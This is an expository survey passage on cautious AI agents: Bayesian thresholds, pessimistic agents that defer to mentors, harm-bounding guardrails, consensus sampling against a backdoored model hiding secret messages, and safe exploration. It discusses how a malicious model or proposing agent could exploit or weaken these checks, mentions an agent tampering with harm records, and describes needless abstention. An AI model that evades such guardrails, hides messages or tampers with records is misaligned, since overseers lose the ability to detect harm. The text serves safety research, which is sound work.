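A designer who worries that a small hypothesis class leaves out the truth can choose an enormous one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest letting an agent consider roughly every world that a computer program could simulate. The class then very probably contains the truth, but the unanimity rule permits nothing. Suppose a robot has opened a door a thousand times without trouble. Some program in the class simulates a door that opens a thousand times and then explodes. That program fits every observation, so the surviving hypotheses disagree about the next attempt. If the door opens again, another program predicts an explosion on the attempt after that. The robot that considered all 256 rules for a washing machine could at least repeat what it had already seen, but this robot can't,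 because its class includes worlds that change over time.

An agent can instead weight its hypotheses by probability and ignore the unlikely ones. The designer first assigns each hypothesis a *prior* probability. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities. An agent that ignores unlikely hypotheses can act far more often than one that requires all hypotheses to agree, but it can also be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that any rule that answers more often than the unanimous one can make errors.

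### Four hypotheses and a threshold

Suppose a flu patient has the rare blood type, and a program may recommend the drug only if the chance of an allergic reaction is at most 10 percent. Four hypotheses fit its records:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance of a reaction in this patient | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is harmless | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| It is slightly risky for everyone | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
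| It often harms people with the rare type, and nobody else | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| It always harms people with the rare type, and nobody else | 2% | 100% | 2% |

Under the unanimity rule, the program abstains because the last two hypotheses predict a chance above 10 percent, even though together they have only a tenth of the weight. If the program instead takes the weighted average of the four predictions, it gets 6.6 percent and recommends the drug.

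A threshold β gives a range of options between these. The program ranks the hypotheses by weight, keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds β, and goes by the worst prediction among them:

- With β = 0.85, it keeps the first two. The worst prediction is 2 percent, so it recommends the drug.
- With β = 0.95, it keeps the first three. The worst prediction is 50 percent, so it abstains.
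- With β = 0.99, it keeps all four, which is the unanimity rule again.

If the drug harms half of all people with the rare type, the program with β = 0.85 exposes this patient to a 50% chance of a reaction.

More records of ordinary patients would not prevent this. Each one who takes the drug without a reaction multiplies the weight of "slightly risky for everyone" by 0.98 relative to "harmless", so after 200 such patients that hypothesis has almost no weight left. But ordinary patients provide no evidence about whether the drug harms people with the rare type, so the weights of the last two hypotheses relative to "harmless" never change. The program's decision about this patient therefore depends on how plausible somebody thought such a reaction was before there were any data.

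An agent can also decline to assign probabilities where it has no basis for them. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) keep a set of admissible ways to evaluate a policy and choose the policy whose worst evaluation is best. The designer then has to make a similar judgment about which evaluations to admit.

### Ambiguous cases and conservative concepts

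In 2016, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed building this kind of caution into advanced AI systems. A system should notice when its training data leave a classification undetermined, and should ask a person only then. They called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. They considered KWIK learners, but efficient ones existed only for simple hypothesis classes. They also considered Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner with a variable for how much brightness matters would be unsure about a bright picture of an American tank, but they warned that the right variables are hard to find in practice. MIRI (2017) published a talk on this research that also covered KWIK learning and a Bayesian view.

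Taylor and colleagues wanted more than good average calibration. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases, but they considered this insufficient when a single error could be highly undesirable. The method also relies on new cases resembling old ones, and they pointed out that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned of the classifier.

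Taylor and colleagues also suggested using ambiguity detection for a second problem, which they called *conservative concepts*. Suppose a system has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates them, it may make tiny screwdrivers, because they fit the rule and cost less. If it learns the narrowest concept, only the 10,000 examples count as screwdrivers, and it can't make any because it can't copy them exactly. They proposed that the concept could contain whatever the learner considers unambiguously a screwdriver.

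With a rich hypothesis class and the unanimity rule, this leads back to the narrowest concept, since at least one hypothesis will exclude any new screwdriver. Weighting the hypotheses would allow a concept of intermediate size, and the threshold would determine how unusual a screwdriver could be and still be included. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

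Researchers have since developed parts of what earlier researchers asked for. Two Bayesian designs have proofs but no implementation for complex worlds. A method that compares several trained models runs on image generators.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the threshold β to whole plans. At each step it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and updates the weights of its world models. It keeps the top models until they cover more than a fraction β of the weight, and then follows the policy

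π_β = argmax over π of [ min over the kept models ν of V(π, ν) ],

where V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in world ν, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it has a mentor who can choose an action in its place. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

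Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy both have nonzero prior weight. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually falls no more than an arbitrarily small amount below the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time, whatever β is. The proofs don't bound how long any of this takes.

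The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, μ the true world, and μ_E a world that is identical to μ until E happens and pays no reward from then on. Let w(μ_E) be its prior weight. Then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first caused it. Nobody has to define E in advance or even think of it, which is a real advantage over a planner that needs a rule for every garden it must not flatten. But the class must contain μ_E, so detecting E can't take more computation than the class allows.

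The proof relies on the same kind of hypothesis as the exploding door. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so μ_E keeps a fixed fraction of μ's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent must include μ_E among its leading models. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a value of zero. The one remaining danger is that misleading observations reduce μ's weight until μ_E drops out of the set. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk by showing that the weight of μ, the true world, falls to 1/c of its prior value with probability at most 1/c.

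The designer sets β and may need to set it very close to 1. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. With β = 0.95, the theorem gives no guarantee about any event whose μ_E has a weight of 5 percent or less. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which raises the weight of the true world. This helps only up to a point, because the ratio between the weights of μ_E and μ doesn't change as long as E hasn't happened. If μ_E starts out a million times less probable than μ, its weight stays below one in a million during that time. The designer also can't look up this ratio for a harm that nobody has thought of.

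The theorem covers good events too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't produce an unprecedented cure unless the mentor does it first. It also doesn't protect against repeats of past events, so once the mentor has flattened one garden, the theorem doesn't prevent the agent from flattening another.

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for an approximate version of the agent, but it goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards at each step, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps and there are about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences. They say the agent is tractable only with very simple model classes.

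*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a successor design that also hands control to a trusted mentor when the agent's uncertainty makes optimizing risky. The agent's total shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than time. The optimizing part of the agent doesn't trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor has done so. Computable approximations are still future work.

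*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies pessimism in a more limited setting, where the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Before trying a new action, the agent adds up the cost so far, the cost of the action, and the worst-case cost of following the safe policy afterwards. If the total exceeds a budget d, it follows the safe policy instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. The budget serves as a threshold, and setting it requires a measure of cost, which Cohen and Hutter's agent does not need.

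### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a guardrail rather than a whole agent. It can reject actions proposed by any agent. They compare it to a committee in which each member has a theory that fits the data, and one of the theories is right. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the committee goes by its most worried member, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may badly overestimate it. The guardrail therefore counts a member's warning only if that member's theory is plausible enough.

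The simplest version picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted chance of harm. In the flu drug example, this is "often harms people with the rare type", with a product of 4 percent, so the guardrail uses that theory's estimate of a 50 percent chance of a reaction. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent's actions usually change the distribution.

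For other data, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep the theory in place n if

P(iₙ) ≥ α · (P(i₁) + P(i₂) + … + P(iₙ)).

For the four hypotheses about the drug, the ratios of the left side to the sum in brackets are 1, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.02. The guardrail keeps two hypotheses with α = 0.1, three with α = 0.05, and all four with α = 0.01. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the kept hypotheses, for any action. The guardrail rejects an action if the highest prediction for it exceeds a limit C.

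Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden subset of the features determines the average reward, and there is one theory for each of the 1,024 possible subsets. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, which makes the most profitable levers the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

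These results are discouraging for the guarantee. Each theory starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, so 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail rejects almost everything. With large α, the guardrail's estimates still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When the true risk was 50 percent, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

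The limit C also needs to be chosen carefully. With C = 0.1, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

The developer has to choose both α and C without knowing the prior weight of the true theory. A small α also helps when one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody *records* harm. As long as the recording works, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

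For rich classes of theories, nobody can calculate the weights exactly or search all the plausible theories for the one that gives the highest probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the weights and the search. They acknowledge that the agent proposing the actions might then learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates. They also can't limit how overcautious the system is, since a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites their risk bounds and proposes a cautious "Scientist AI" based on a posterior over theories.

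### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares trained generative models instead of hypotheses about the world. It addresses harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or a planted security flaw in a long program. One of the models may produce such outputs, and the operator doesn't know which.

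The operator supplies k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a model at random and samples an output y from it.
2. It calculates the probability with which each of the k models would have produced y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

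If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If they would produce an image with probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83 percent. If a sabotaged model would produce an image containing a secret message half the time, but each of the others would produce it only once in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about 6 in a billion.

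For every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, with three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two models each have a risk of one in a million, the overall risk is at most 1 in 100,000, even if the third model is entirely malicious. The bound holds because the chance of returning a particular output in one round is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models. It doesn't require a definition of "unsafe". But at least s models must be safe, and Kalai and colleagues say that this assumption is neither trivial nor inherently justified. It is more plausible for a backdoor planted in one model than for jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

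How often the algorithm abstains depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds, or 35 percent after ten. Two harmless language models writing long texts may overlap far less, because small differences in style multiply over many words. If the overlap is one in a million and the third model contributes nothing, the algorithm needs about 1.4 million rounds to answer half the time, and the bound on its risk is then 1.4 million times the safe models' risk.

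The operator sets the trade-off through R and s, and lower values make the algorithm safer but less useful. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce abstention without raising the worst-case risk. Each round takes one sample and k probability calculations, so the computation is feasible. In a test with the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in every image. Over 30 prompts the algorithm never returned such an image. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. However, both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

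*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often, and that malicious models can weaken it by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. Its own version never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected outputs with the best acceptance probabilities. In the paper's experiments, this was both safer and more useful than the original. The theoretical case is weaker, because the proof treats the chance that every round fails as negligible, but with little overlap and few rounds, nearly every answer comes from the rejected outputs. By the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, any rule that always answers can have a worst-case risk of at least 1/Z times that of the safe models, where Z is the chance that the original algorithm accepts an output in one round. For example, if Z is one in a thousand, the risk can be at least a thousand times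 that of the safe models.

Agents can also abstain less by working with one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) does this to stop hidden traits passing from one language model to another through training data. A strict rule that takes the minimum of the probabilities abstained on far more test prompts than a rule that takes the median of the probabilities from two reference models and a base model.

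### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement among models can't reveal an error that they all share, just as unanimous hypotheses can all be wrong when the truth is missing from the class. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how much this matters for four language models from different families. Here are its results for three sets of mathematics problems:

| Problems | Accuracy if the panel always answers | Unanimous: coverage | Unanimous: accuracy | Three of four agree: coverage | Three of four agree: accuracy |
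|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

No longer requiring the panel to be unanimous raised coverage considerably and reduced accuracy only a little. But on two tests that go beyond mathematics, even unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time on GPQA and 70.2 percent on MMLU-Pro. A stricter threshold can't improve these results, because the panel already agrees completely.

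*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks for a further signal in how a panel of medical models reaches agreement over several rounds of discussion. Its method, ProbeGuard, uses past cases to set a threshold for abstaining that guarantees a limit on the error rate among the answers it lets through. Counter-evidence overturned more of the panels' wrong agreements (14.0 to 26.5 percent) than their correct ones (3.3 to 5.5 percent), but most of the wrong agreements survived.

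## When refusing to act is not safe

Doing nothing is one of an agent's options, and it has effects of its own. By contrast, a panel of models that abstains on a medical question does nothing to the patient.

Refusing to act carries little risk for Stern and Juba's planner. It abstains only when it finds no plan, before it has taken any action. When it does find a plan, the result of every step is certain, so it never has to stop halfway. Its model also assumes that the state changes only when the agent acts, so nothing can get worse while it waits. That assumption suits a truck parked at A, but not a patient with flu, whose illness continues while the program waits for better records.

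A surgeon can't stay idle at all. Suppose a surgical robot meets unexpected bleeding, and two hypotheses about its source fit everything the robot has observed:

| Option | Chance of survival if a vein is bleeding | Chance of survival if an artery is bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp the vessel | 95% | 40% |
| Pack the wound | 80% | 60% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 5% |

Every option has different predicted effects under the two hypotheses, so the unanimity rule permits none of them. The robot then issues no command, which amounts to choosing the last row, doing nothing. That is the worst choice under both hypotheses. A robot that chose the option with the best worst case would pack the wound.

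Most guarantees for abstaining agents rest on an often unstated premise that the agent has a default behavior with acceptable results wherever it may have to abstain. In robotics, the usual default is to stop. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) points out that one earlier method for exploring unknown terrain assumes that the vehicle can stop in finite time, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Even a car can enter a state from which it will crash whatever it does next, so it has to abstain before it reaches that state.

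### Delegating to an advisor

An agent with no harmless default and no help may have no way to guarantee a good outcome. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as the agent keeps taking it. The other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns nothing forever. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and it has to take one. No algorithm can do well both in this world and in the world where the two actions are swapped.

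An advisor who never enters traps solves the problem in one step. Suppose exactly one of two actions, a and b, leads to the trap. The agent delegates its first move to the advisor, who takes a. The agent can then deduce that b leads to the trap, although nobody has tried it.

Kosoy's general algorithm works with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. From time to time, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and starts following the best policy for it. The agent takes the policy's next action if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. This is a form of the unanimity rule, but the hypotheses only have to agree that the action avoids traps. They may disagree about its other effects, so the agent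 can learn from the result. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so its safety is highly probable but not certain.

The advisor doesn't have to be very good. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has at least a small probability ε of taking the best action. Where no action is dangerous, an advisor who chooses at random may qualify. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would do no better than chance, but Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance.

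Over a horizon of about a million steps, the agent loses on the order of 32,000 steps' worth of reward in total and delegates on the order of 32 times. Both figures leave out a factor that grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. For a hundred hypotheses, N^1.5 is 1,000, so the guarantee is weak unless there are few hypotheses or the horizon is very long.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

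In realistic environments, an agent rarely meets the same state twice, and nobody can list all the hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an agent that doesn't need such a list. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Small risks at each step lower a product much more than an average, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand steps.

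The agent never observes these probabilities, because in reality it can see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want both the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks, to shrink to zero as T grows.

To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*. If x is the current input, x′ an earlier one, μ(x, y) the chance that action y avoids catastrophe, and m the mentor's policy, then

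|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, the action that the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe here as the mentor's own choice would be.

They first prove that this isn't enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a chance of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

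An agent that acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections of the range. It guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries a tiny risk, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived. Asking 10,000 well-placed questions would solve this case, but on a longer run an adversary can divide the range into more sections. Plaut and colleagues show that for any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, the worst-case gap between its chance of survival and the mentor's approaches 1.

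The proof works because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, the agent can achieve both goals. A finite Littlestone dimension for the class is enough, as is a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated in any one region.

The algorithm combines a standard learner with a distance check. The learner weights each policy in the class, lowers the weights of policies that don't match the mentor's answers, and proposes an action for each input. The check measures the distance from the current input to the nearest earlier one for which the mentor gave that same action as an answer. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. When the learner proposes braking in fog, for example, the agent checks whether it has seen the mentor brake in similar conditions. The learner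 keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. The agent uses a lower threshold for longer runs, so the total risk can shrink as T grows.

### Irreversible worlds

An agent with a job to do must both avoid catastrophe and get the job done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that collect rewards in a world with infinitely many states, where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

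They measure the agent's loss by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier results instead compared the agent with a better policy in the states the agent had reached. By that standard, an agent that has driven a car off a cliff incurs no further loss at the bottom, since no policy could do better from there.

The extension needs no new algorithm. Local generalization now applies to what happens next, so the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same range of next states. If we count any departure from that range as a catastrophe, the earlier theorem limits the total chance of a departure to some small number R. The agent can lose at most the whole reward of T steps through a departure, so the expected loss is at most about T × R. Since R shrinks to zero as T grows, the expected loss per step also shrinks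 to zero.

If n numbers describe a state, both the loss and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, but often only slightly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks on the following share of steps:

| Numbers describing a state | Run of a million steps | Run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

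With ten numbers, the share falls to 1 percent only after about 10⁴⁴ steps, because the questions have to cover the whole space of states, which grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect an initial set of recorded demonstrations would reduce the number of questions considerably.

### What the mentor and the distance measure must provide

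Both theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, follows a fixed policy and would always give the same answer in the same state. They also assume that the agent knows a learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's. Since the theorems only compare the agent with the mentor, the agent is no safer than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

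The assumption about similarity is just as demanding. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would have to place them far apart. The agent needs only a way to compute distances, not the description itself. But those distances have to be right, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built such a detector.

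In the flu example, a patient with the rare blood type may match a hundred earlier patients on every recorded fact except blood type. If the distance measure gives blood type no special weight, the agent treats this patient as familiar and may give the drug without asking. Choosing such a measure is the same error as leaving the true hypothesis out of the class.

Kosoy's agent doesn't need a distance measure, because with finitely many states it can learn about each one separately. It can also outperform its advisor, while Plaut and colleagues only guarantee that their agent will come close to its mentor's performance. But Kosoy has to assume that the true hypothesis is on a finite list, and the agent has to calculate the probability of each hypothesis on it.

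### Exploring outward from a safe region

An agent without a mentor can sometimes extend what it knows in small steps, if it starts with an action it knows is safe and small changes in its actions have only small effects. Suppose a washing machine breaks when its drum vibrates by more than 10 units. The designer knows that 400 revolutions per minute produce 4 units, and that changing the speed by 50 never changes the vibration by more than 1 unit. Every speed from 400 to 700 must then be safe. The machine tries 700 and measures 6 units, which makes speeds up to 900 safe. At 900 it measures 9 units, so it can go to 950.

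The machine learns from its own actions, unlike an agent that acts only when all its hypotheses predict the same outcome. Before it tried 700, its hypotheses all predicted a vibration of at most 10 but differed on the exact value, so the measurement of 6 eliminated many of them.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, apply this idea to systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. Their method needs at least one control setting known to be safe, and one known to bring the system back to where someone can reset it. It estimates how likely each setting is to keep the system safe and to allow a reset, with a margin of error for each estimate. It then repeats these steps:

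1. Find the settings that meet both required probabilities even after subtracting the margin of error.
2. Among those, try the one about which the model is most uncertain.
3. Update the estimates, and stop once no permitted setting is very uncertain.

The method is proven to stop after a limited number of rounds and, with high probability, to try only settings that meet the safety requirement. The requirement applies to each moment separately. If it allows a 10 percent chance that the system is outside the safe region at any given moment, the chance that the system leaves the region at some point during a run can be higher.

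The need for resets rules out some applications. Brogat-Motte and colleagues mention chemical reactors, which operators can often reset only before irreversible reactions begin. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues remove the need for resets in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025). Their agent starts in a region where it can stay indefinitely under every model of its motion that fits the data. An aircraft circling at a safe height might be in such a region for as long as its fuel lasts.

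The agent follows a plan only if, under *every* plausible model, it would obey all the safety limits and get back to the region. The plan must also reach an informative state under *at least one* plausible model. The agent learns from what it observes in that state or, if it ends up elsewhere, from the difference between the predicted path and the real one, which shows where the model was wrong. With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout, and after a finite time it has learned enough to perform close to the best it could safely achieve. It doesn't have to go back to the region after each excursion, as long as it always could. Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

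An agent can partly protect itself from reaching a point where all its options are uncertain by planning ahead to keep a safe one available. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) require every plan to end in a set of states known to be safe, which guarantees that the agent has a safe action at every later step. The guarantee holds if the agent follows this rule from the start, its models are right, and nothing outside them intervenes.

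### What safe steps can never reach

Suppose the washing machine's drum resonates between 1,000 and 1,200 revolutions per minute, and its vibration exceeds the limit only in that range. The machine raises its speed in smaller and smaller steps as it approaches 1,000, so it never tries 1,400, which would be safe. Prajapat and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with whole policies, because the set of safe policies generally falls into separate pieces and an agent that may execute only safe policies can't cross from one to another. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies connected to those already known to be safe. Somebody who knows that 1,400 is safe could give it to the machine as a second starting point for exploration.

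Stricter safety requirements also reduce how much the agent learns. Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a square area with strong disturbances in one part, and let their method try 1,000 settings. It explored a much smaller range of settings with an allowed risk of 10 percent than with 50 percent. Its mean squared error in predicting the safety of randomly chosen settings was 0.70 at 10 percent, 0.37 at 50 percent, and 0.002 with no safety limit.

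The designer has to assume some degree of smoothness, usually expressed as a number. Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that a designer who is unsure of this number can choose a cautious value, which slows exploration. But no value helps when the harm depends on a yes-or-no fact. For example, if a drug is dangerous for people with a rare blood type, its risk doesn't rise gradually between ordinary blood and the rare type.

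### NOAM: a safe plan first, then a risky one

Another response to needless refusal is to take risks, but only when caution fails. NOAM, the algorithm from Mordoch and colleagues that keeps both a safe and an optimistic action model, handles each new problem as follows:

1. It looks for a plan with the safe model, which permits an action only within the convex hull of its past successes. If it finds one, it carries it out.
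2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan with the optimistic model, which permits whatever past failures don't rule out, and tries that.
3. If there is no such plan, or the plan fails, it explores until it has taken 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts.
4. It updates both models with everything it has observed.

While exploring, NOAM prefers actions whose success it can't predict. Failures never enlarge the safe model, but they help NOAM find these actions. Suppose the delivery robot has climbed the ramp with 3 kg at charge 4 and failed with 3 kg at charge 2. It doesn't need to try 3 kg at charge 1, because if that worked, charge 2 would lie between two successes and would have worked too.

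Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM on nine domains, with 80 training problems and 20 test problems in each. Here are the results for the two learned models on the test problems, and for the whole loop during training:

| Domain | Solved with the safe model | Solved with the optimistic model | Unworkable plans from the optimistic model | Solved by NOAM during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97% | 97% | 3% | 94% |
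| Depots | 71% | 94% | 1% | 94% |
| Driverlog | 53% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Farmland | 95% | 91% | 5% | 98% |
| Pogo | 81% | 24% | 76% | 75% |
| Rovers | 50% | 88% | 0% | 56% |
| Sailing | 71% | 63% | 17% | 67% |
| Satellite | 24% | 71% | 2% | 40% |
| Sword | 96% | 93% | 7% | 99% |

Neither model is better in every domain. In Driverlog, a delivery domain, the safe model fell short only because planning programs ran out of time. In Pogo, a crafting task from the video game *Minecraft*, three quarters of the optimistic model's plans didn't work.

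In Sword, another *Minecraft* task, crafting sticks adds four to the player's supply. In training, NOAM had always crafted them with none in stock, so it learned that the action *sets* the number of sticks to four. The safe model allowed crafting only when the player had no sticks, so the error never mattered. The optimistic model dropped that precondition and made false predictions whenever the player already had some.

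Caution also slowed learning. A version of NOAM without the safe model solved more problems in Rovers (66 percent) and Satellite (44 percent). Mordoch and colleagues explain that this version solved some of the same problems with optimistic plans, whose actions could reveal something new. A plan from the safe model contains only actions that NOAM already knows will succeed.

NOAM's safety guarantee covers only the plans it makes with the safe model, not any step of an optimistic plan or of exploration. For those steps, Mordoch and colleagues assume the harmless default again, that an action the agent can't take leaves the state unchanged. Under this assumption, a robot that fails to climb the ramp is still at the bottom. But if the robot can tip over halfway up, even one of the 50,000 permitted failures may be too many. The assumption also doesn't cover actions that the agent can take but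 that have a different effect than predicted, as with the sticks.

A designer could let the optimistic model use only reversible actions, much as the planner for robots on the Moon acts on assumptions only where a mistake would only waste time. Someone would then have to know which actions are reversible, and that requires knowing something about their effects.

### Mentors who make mistakes, tire or answer late

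Human mentors make mistakes, even though they seem the most natural safeguard for an agent that can't safely wait. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps without causing one. An agent that does nearly as well as this mentor is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe over that many steps.

In Kosoy's model, a mistake can do lasting damage even if nothing bad happens at the time. Suppose an advisor once takes an action that usually leads to a trap, but this time it doesn't. According to the true hypothesis, the advisor would never take that action, so the agent deletes the true hypothesis and may later repeat the action itself. The clerk who recorded a wrong blood type did the same kind of delayed damage.

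An agent can allow for an adviser's mistakes by treating advice as evidence that may be unreliable. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of agents that learned from an expert's data before acting. When the expert was often mistaken, the data helped less, and in the worst case not at all, but the agents still learned to act well eventually. A mostly adversarial expert could leave them worse off than having no expert, because the data suggested they were in a different world from the real one. These agents could recover from bad choices, but the agents of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues may not be able to.

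Adding mentors doesn't necessarily help. The guarantee against an unprecedented event in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* lasts only until one of the mentors causes that event, so one careless mentor out of ten can end it.

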